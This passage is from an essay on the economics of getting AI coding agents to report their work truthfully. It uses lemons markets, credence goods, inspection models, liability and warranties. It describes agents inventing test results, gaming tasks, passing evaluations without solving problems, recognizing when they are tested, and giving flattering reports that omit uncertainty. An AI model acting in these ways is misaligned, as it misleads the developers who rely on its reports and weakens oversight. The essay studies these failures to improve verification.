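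A confession doesn't repair the work, and the main answer can still be misleading, so a person or a program has to read the confession too. It also can't include errors that the model didn't detect. Confessions therefore address the first two faults in the table and deliberate cases of the third, but not most silent failures.

Confident error needs a different reward. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model that guesses always does at least as well as one that admits doubt. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that this teaches models to guess. The remedy is to subtract k points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering then earns an average of

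p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p > k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI's own comparison on short factual questions shows how much the scoring matters.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
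| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on the usual measure, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. The comparison doesn't show that a new penalty caused the difference, because the two models also differ in other ways.

Penalizing confident errors is harder with coding agents than with factual questions. A factual question has a known answer, but the grader of a code change often has only tests, so an agent that confidently submits faulty code gets full marks if the code passes them. The penalty also has to suit the task. If it is too high, the agent will give up on work it could have done, and the developer will have to do it by hand. The agent could avoid some of this by submitting its attempt and stating what it is unsure about, so the developer knows where to start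 checking.

### Whether harder tasks offset the improvement

On tests that stay the same between models, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly report their work more truthfully than those of early 2026. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic's models, where several different tests show improvement. But GPT-5.6 Sol's record in June is a reason not to assume that each new model will be more truthful than the last. Part of the gain could also come from models recognizing that they are being tested.

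Developers also give better agents longer tasks, and a longer report contains more claims that could be false. Suppose an agent's report on a small task makes five claims, each with a 1% chance of being false. About 5% of its reports contain at least one false claim. A better agent with a false-claim rate of 0.25% takes on a task eight times as large and makes 40 claims. Almost 10% of its reports now contain a false one, although each claim is four times as reliable. (This treats the claims as independent. False claims probably cluster in the sessions that went badly, which would lower both percentages.)

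The developer is still better off for the same amount of work, because eight small tasks with the older agent would also have produced 40 claims, with a 33% chance that at least one was false. Harder tasks can therefore leave each report as likely to contain a false claim as before, while still reducing false claims per hour of work. The false claim may be harder to find, though, because it is now among 39 true ones, and later parts of a long task may already depend on it.

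## Whether those who could make agents more honest have reason to

A more truthful report from an agent saves checking time, though it may also let some faults through. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and 20 of the results are faulty. Fully checking one result takes 30 minutes and finds any fault. If the agent reports "done" each time, the developer can't tell which results to doubt, so she checks them all, which takes 50 hours.

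Another agent does work of the same quality but flags 30 tasks as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 faulty ones. She checks only the flagged tasks, which takes 15 hours, and misses two faults. The flags save her 35 hours, so she is better off unless the missed faults lose her more than 17.5 hours each on average.

If each missed fault takes up five hours, she saves 25 hours over the 100 tasks, which is worth $25 a task at $100 an hour. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output spent about $19 on tokens per pull request. At that price, she would gain by paying twice as much for the agent with the accurate flags, provided she could recognize it. The flags also have to be selective, because if an agent flagged all 100 tasks, it would hide nothing, but she would again spend 50 hours checking.

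She also needs to notice if the flags get worse, for example after the vendor replaces the model. Suppose she spot-checks 7 of the 70 unflagged tasks at random, which takes 3.5 hours. On average she finds one fault per 17.5 hours of checking. If each missed fault would lose her five hours, the spot checks take more time than they directly save. But if the agent started missing ten faults per 100 tasks instead of two, 28 spot checks over 400 tasks would turn up about four faults instead of about one, and she would know to stop relying on the flags.

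The developer gets these savings, but the vendor largely determines how truthfully the agent reports. The vendor has a commercial reason to spend money on honesty only if honesty brings in revenue or prevents a loss.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to show how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so all cars sell at one price. At $10,000, only owners who value their car at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better remaining cars won't sell either, and buyers again find the price too high. The same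 happens at any price, so no cars are sold, even though each could be sold at a price that benefits both sides.

The argument depends on sellers knowing more than buyers, which is partly true of coding agents. A vendor has tested its model on many more cases than any one customer has seen, though it doesn't know which particular report is false. The argument also depends on good and bad products selling at the same price. Agents differ in price, but a customer who pays more for a stronger model can't tell how much of the extra money buys accurate reports.

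The argument's claim that good sellers withdraw from the market is the part that applies least well to agents. The owner of a good car can keep driving it, but a vendor gains nothing by keeping an honest model off the market. Vendors are more likely to keep selling but spend less on honesty than customers would pay for if they could see it. The market for agents can therefore survive while hidden quality leaves them less honest than they should be.

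Agents hiring other agents is closer to Akerlof's case. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a planning agent that finds another agent in a public directory and pays it to summarize the indemnification clauses of some contracts. The hired agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track which party indemnifies which. The summary is wrong, and the planning agent copies it into the final document. The planning agent, as the buyer, can't inspect the seller and may never deal with it again.

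Dishonest sellers also harm honest ones. In Akerlof's account, the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place. Similarly, code reviewers who can't tell careful authors from careless ones read everyone's work with the same suspicion.

### Quality that stays hidden after the purchase

A used-car buyer learns after the purchase whether the car is any good, but the quality of other purchases, such as many repairs, may stay unclear. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for these. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) distinguishes them from search goods, such as clothes, which people can judge before buying, and experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge after consuming them. An agent's report can contain claims of all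 three kinds.

| Claim in the report | When the developer can find out | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| "The project builds" | At once, by building it | Search |
| "I ran the tests and they passed" | At once with a session log, perhaps never without one | Search or credence |
| "The shop now rejects every expired code" | When shoppers try old codes | Experience |
| "The change adds no security weakness" | Perhaps never | Credence |

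A log can therefore let the developer check claims she would otherwise have to take on trust, but not the last claim.

Credence goods cause the most trouble when the same expert decides what the customer needs and then sells it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes customers who worry about paying for services they never received and about receiving treatment they didn't need. A coding agent also decides what work is needed and then does it. A vendor that charges by the token earns more when the agent does unnecessary work, and one that charges a flat fee saves money when the agent skips a test.

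Letting customers see what the expert did may not be enough. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) used language models to simulate both experts and their customers. When customers could verify which treatment they had received, none of them approached an expert. The experts had mostly set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable whatever the problem was, and the customers expected to be given that treatment. Models from 2025 playing a stylized game are weak evidence about software buyers, but the reason applies to agents too, because a log of everything an agent did doesn't show the developer what it should have done.

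### Which side should do the measuring

Buyers and sellers both spend effort finding out what a product is like. Barzel (1982) argues in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* that if measuring costs both sides the same, the seller should do it, because the seller measures each item only once. Buyers who want only the best quarter of the items have to inspect about four for each one they take, and later buyers inspect some of the same items again.

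The cost can be surprisingly high. Barzel mentions a sporting goods store that sold some sneakers for almost a third of the usual price because their size markings were missing. Presumably the store expected that measuring the shoes, and perhaps convincing customers that nothing else was wrong with them, would cost more than half the retail price.

Agent-written code without a record of how the agent tested it resembles those sneakers. The agent's software can log each command at almost no cost. Without that record, the developer, her reviewer and a later maintainer may each have to work out what the agent tested. If each spends ten minutes on this, at $100 an hour, it costs $50 in total. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes the same point about research papers, where an author structures an argument once but every reader who wants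 to verify it has to spend effort reconstructing it.

Barzel's conclusion doesn't hold for everything in a report, because the buyer can check some things more easily than the seller can. The developer knows better than the agent what she wanted, and her customers find out whether the shop works for them by using it. When buyers can easily discover defects through use, Barzel expects sellers to offer a warranty instead of inspecting every item.

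The conclusion also depends on the developer trusting the agent's record. If she doesn't, she repeats the tests and the record saves her nothing. Where quality is hard to measure and a warranty would be too expensive, Barzel expects sellers to rely on brand names, because one bad product damages sales of the brand's other products.

### Which side should bear the loss

A legal rule can give the vendor a reason to be careful where the market doesn't. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff propose that courts assign the loss to the "cheapest cost avoider", the side that was in the better position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. Courts then don't have to decide whether a precaution would have been worthwhile, which the older negligence test they criticize requires.

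The vendor is almost certainly the cheapest cost avoider for false claims about tests. Suppose 1,000 customers would each have to spend $20,000, or $20 million in total, on software that compares agents' reports with session logs. If the vendor can build that software once for $2 million, the customers shouldn't each have to pay for their own.

The answer is different when an agent deletes a live database, because the vendor can make such actions rarer but only the customer decides what the agent may access and whether there is a backup. When an agent misunderstands an instruction, the answer depends on whether the instruction was unclear or the agent ignored a clear one. Vendors' contracts put nearly all of these losses on the customer, which makes sense for the missing backup but not for the invented test.

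### How much checking deters a false report

A simple inspection model can show how often someone would have to catch a vendor's agent before honesty pays. Suppose the vendor gains g from each overstated report that nobody detects, and loses L from each one that a customer catches. If customers catch a share q of them, overstating pays on average when

(1 − q)g − qL > 0.

Checking therefore deters it only if

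q ≥ g / (g + L).

The less often customers catch a false report, the more each discovery has to cost the vendor.

| Share of overstatements caught | Smallest loss that deters |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × g |
| 20% | 4 × g |
| 5% | 19 × g |
| 1% | 99 × g |

If checking catches only half of the overstatements in the reports customers check, they have to check twice as many reports. With L = 4g, that means 40% of reports instead of 20%.

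Vendors decide how hard to train a model against overstating, not what each report says, so g and L are averages over many reports. With repeat customers, L can be large. The company with the doubling order spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, which is about $10,300 a year in revenue for the vendor. If each discovered false report raises the chance that the customer leaves by one percentage point, the vendor loses $103 on average. If an undetected one is worth $5 to the vendor, customers need to catch only about 5% of false reports to make them unprofitable.

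But customers also decide whether to check. If a check takes half an hour and an undetected false report wastes 17.5 hours, checking saves time only when more than one report in 35 is false. If false reports become rarer than that, customers who consider only their own time will stop checking, which weakens the deterrent against false reports.

If the vendor and its customers keep adjusting to each other, the model settles where one report in 35 is false and customers check just often enough to remove the vendor's gain from false reports. A larger penalty would then mainly let customers check less often. Shortening the check from 30 minutes to six would do more for honesty, because checking would be worthwhile until only one report in 175 was false.

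This assumes that vendors respond quickly and that each customer acts alone. A customer who makes an agent's false report public also helps everyone else but isn't paid for it, which is a reason to expect customers to check too little.

### Why firms may check too little

That shortfall is central to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

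wt / S,

where w is the wage of an expert, t the time until the result shows whether the work was right, and S the expert's accumulated experience. If results take twice as long to appear and experience falls by a fifth, the cost rises to 2.5 times its old level.

Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall because agents take over the junior work through which people become experts. Experts who check agents' work also produce training data that helps automate their own jobs. As automation keeps getting cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

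Firms automate those tasks anyway if other people bear part of the damage. Suppose a check costs $50 and prevents an average of $80 of damage, half of which would fall on the firm and half on its customers. The check would save the firm only $40, so the firm skips it, even though checking would leave the firm and its customers $30 better off in total. Catalini and colleagues argue that this leads to a "lemons market for agentic labor", in which cheap, unchecked work crowds out checked work because buyers can't tell them apart.

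The model fits some of what has happened. At the company with the doubling order, for example, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as volume grew. But the paper contains no data, and its forecast depends on verification remaining slow human work. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how agents change what firms buy from outside, accepts that agents often reduce the cost of assembling work more than the cost of defending it. It adds that if checking is expensive only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, the problem should shrink as those tools improve.

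The benchmark by Yang and colleagues showed that tools for finding bugs are improving. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the agents they check. Still, the cost of checking for many ordinary bugs is falling, even if the cost of judging what the software should do is not.

Markets might also restrain agents more than Catalini and colleagues allow. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models agents that divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to appearing to succeed, for example by passing an evaluation without solving the problem. In the model, this diversion makes useful AI work scarcer, so each additional unit of it is worth more. An agent that also cares about its firm's profit therefore has a reason to divert less.

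In this model, getting every firm to spend more on verification doesn't necessarily make people better off. Wages rise when all firms verify more, which makes useful AI work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help, so Pinter's results support changing the mix of spending more than simply adding checks. The results also depend on agents caring about profit. The only numbers are weak evidence because they come from asking leading AI models, the kind of systems whose behavior is in doubt, for plausible values. The AI models' central answers implied little diversion for now.

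### What vendors gain from honesty

Repeat business is one incentive, and vendors' own use of their agents may be a stronger one. When an Anthropic engineer relies on a false report from Claude, Anthropic pays for the wasted work. In the inspection model, a vendor that deceives itself gains nothing (g = 0), so any chance of discovery would deter it. Barzel makes a related point about home production, where a person who carries out every step has no reason to measure excessively.

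This incentive is limited because a vendor mainly notices the faults its own engineers run into. Those engineers know the agents well and work on an unusual kind of software. A model's reports could be accurate in their work and still mislead a small shop whose owner can't read code.

Token pricing also works against honesty, because a vendor earns less if its agent reports early that a task is hopeless. If the agent stops after using $5 of tokens instead of $19, the vendor loses $14 in revenue, though it also saves the cost of the computing. The developer saves that $14, plus $50 of her time if stopping early spares her a 30-minute check. The two could therefore agree on a higher price that leaves both better off, but only if she can tell that the agent stops when it should.

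Benchmarks that reward guessing over admitting doubt are another problem. Customer ratings may also be a problem, because a developer who rates a session right after it ends hasn't yet seen any hidden faults and is partly rating the agent's report on its work.

Vendors that sell AI review also earn money when customers doubt an agent's work. If a team could trust its agent to flag the changes that need review, it might buy reviews for 30 of every 100 changes instead of all 100. At $20 per review, that would cut the vendor's revenue from those reviews from $2,000 to $600. Nothing suggests that any vendor makes its agents less honest for this reason, and a vendor that did would risk losing customers to competitors. But the lost review revenue would offset some of what a vendor gains from making its agents' reports more reliable.

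A developer who uses an agent may prefer a flattering report of its work. She needs an accurate account for her own decisions, but a confident description may get her change through review faster. If her employer counts merged pull requests, she could gain from an agent that leaves uncertainty out of its reports. Inside a company she has a fair amount to lose, because her reputation is at stake. A stranger who sends one change to an open-source project has much less to lose. The agent's vendor has that stranger as its customer, not the project's maintainer.

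These incentives haven't had the same effect on every vendor. In Gray Swan's December tests, some competitors' agents gamed their tasks far more often than those from OpenAI and Anthropic. All of these vendors sell in the same market, so competition has not yet forced every one to meet the best vendors' standard.

### Do buyers pay for reliability?

The most direct evidence would be a price difference between two equally capable agents, one more truthful than the other. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It would be hard to make because the strongest models also tend to do well on honesty tests, so a high price could reflect either quality.

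Some customers buy AI reviews, and others buy insurance against AI errors. This shows that they will pay for correct work, but not that they would pay more for an honest report. A customer may well buy reviews because she doesn't believe the reports.

Software purchases give some indirect evidence. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, compare the cost of buying a program with the cost of building it with agents, including verification, maintenance and the expected cost of failure. They cite a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses in which 32% said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed. Yet purchased software's share of US investment has grown, and so have tracked installations of commercial programs.

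Buyers may be paying software companies partly to take responsibility for making the product work. They may also stay because switching is troublesome or their existing programs work well together. Malo and colleagues don't separate these reasons, and they warn that the survey doesn't show how much spending was displaced or whether the home-built tools are reliable.

Customers who build their own tools have more to lose from a false report, because they deal with the agent directly rather than through a software company. If many more customers build their own, demand for honest agents should rise, but many of these customers will also be worse at recognizing an honest agent.

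### Paying by result

Charging only for successful work moves the cost of failed attempts to the vendor, but it can also make overstating success more profitable. Under token pricing, the vendor receives its $19 whether or not the agent's report is true. If it charges $40 per successful change instead, a false claim of success earns it $40.

A refund alone doesn't remove this temptation. If the vendor only has to return the $40 when a customer notices, it loses nothing by trying (L is zero), and customers would have to catch every false claim. With a penalty of four times the fee on top of the refund, they would need to catch only 20%. The contract also needs a definition of success that the agent can't influence, such as passing tests the customer keeps hidden.

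Customers could defer part of the payment to account for faults that appear late. Barzel explains authors' royalties as a way for publisher and author to avoid estimating a book's sales beforehand, since later sales determine the payment. Similarly, a vendor could receive a quarter of its fee only if a change needs no repair for 90 days. The customer would still have some control over the outcome, since she decides how carefully to test the change and when to call something a repair.

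### Warranties and liability

The fixed payment suggested earlier for false claims about tests looks more practical because it meets Barzel's two conditions for a warranty: the seller can cheaply verify a complaint, and the buyer could not easily have caused the defect.

Suppose a false claim is worth $5 to the vendor and customers catch one in twenty. A payment of $95 per proven case would deter it. If 2% of sessions contained such a claim, roughly the rate of severe misrepresentation in real sessions, the vendor would pay less than ten cents per session on average (0.02 × 0.05 × $95). If customers automated the comparison, they would catch more false claims and the vendor would pay more, but a much smaller payment per case would then be enough to deter them. If a vendor refuses even so small a payment, its customers have reason to wonder how often its reports are false.

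The warranty wouldn't cover a confident mistake that the agent didn't detect. Full liability for faulty code would cover it, and Catalini and colleagues favor strict liability and mandatory insurance because firms would then pay for more of the damage they cause. By the cheapest-cost-avoider test, full liability goes too far if the vendor also has to pay for losses that the customer could have prevented by keeping a backup. It works better for people outside the contract, such as a shopper whose data leaks. The shopper can do almost nothing to prevent the leak, so the loss should fall first on the company that released the software.

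Liability also works only if someone can show what happened and the defendant can pay. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. They add that insurers can't price the rest until companies report incidents in a standard form and keep records of what their agents did.

### Published honesty rates

If buyers could compare vendors' rates of false reports, they could reward the vendors with lower rates. The used-car buyers in Akerlof's model can't reward better sellers this way because they can't judge a car's quality before buying it. But measuring the rate of false reports is expensive. A tester needs about 2,300 sessions with each agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that makes a false report in 1% of sessions from one that does so in 2%. At half an hour per session, that takes 1,150 hours per agent, which costs $115,000 at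 $100 an hour.

No single customer would pay this much to choose a coding tool, but split among 1,000 customers it comes to $115 each. A vendor can easily afford this amount but can also choose which results to publish. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of how disclosure affects the adoption of AI systems, simulates a market in which some bad systems are as accurate as the good ones but worse in another respect. Their sellers have a reason to advertise accuracy voluntarily. Similarly, a vendor could publish its agent's low rate of invented tests and leave out how often the agent is confidently wrong.

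An independent tester with a fixed set of measures would be better. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund such work because everyone benefits from it. Models often recognize tests, so the tester would also need customers' permission to judge real sessions.

### Evidence attached to each submission

Attaching test results and session logs to a change helps everyone who reads it later, including maintainers who have no contract with the vendor. It also makes false claims easier to catch, which appears to be the more effective approach under the inspection model. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work with a trustworthy record of its origin.

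The evidence has to come from a source the agent can't write to. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points out that if AI can generate the attestations, buyers again can't tell good sellers from bad ones. An agent's statement that all tests passed is therefore much weaker evidence than a record that the project's own test server creates and signs. Even a genuine record shows only which tests ran, so someone still has to judge whether they were the right ones.

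### Charges for submitting

Where a flood of weak submissions is the problem, a project could ask for a deposit and return it if the submission turns out to be reasonable. In the earlier example, an agent produced a security report in 15 minutes, an accepted one was worth 20 hours to the sender, and sending it paid at a 1.25% chance of acceptance. With a deposit worth three hours, which the sender loses if the project rejects the report, the chance has to be at least

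(0.25 + 3) / (20 + 3) ≈ 14%.

If each report takes three hours to judge and is only just worth sending, the project would spend about 21 hours on review for every report it accepts, instead of 240.

The sender can usually prevent wasted review most easily, because she can reject a bad report before anyone else has to read it. But a deposit worth three hours of a programmer's time is a lot of money for a student or someone in a poor country. A project that keeps the deposits also gains by rejecting reports, so the money should go elsewhere.

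A deposit refunded for accurate reports wouldn't have helped curl much this autumn, when most reports pointed to something real and the team had too many of them. Senders would have to pay the maintainers for accurate reports too. A company that scans open-source projects with its own agents could pay maintainers for the time they spend judging its findings, or do more of the sorting and fixing itself. Having to pay would also give it a reason to stop reporting ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.
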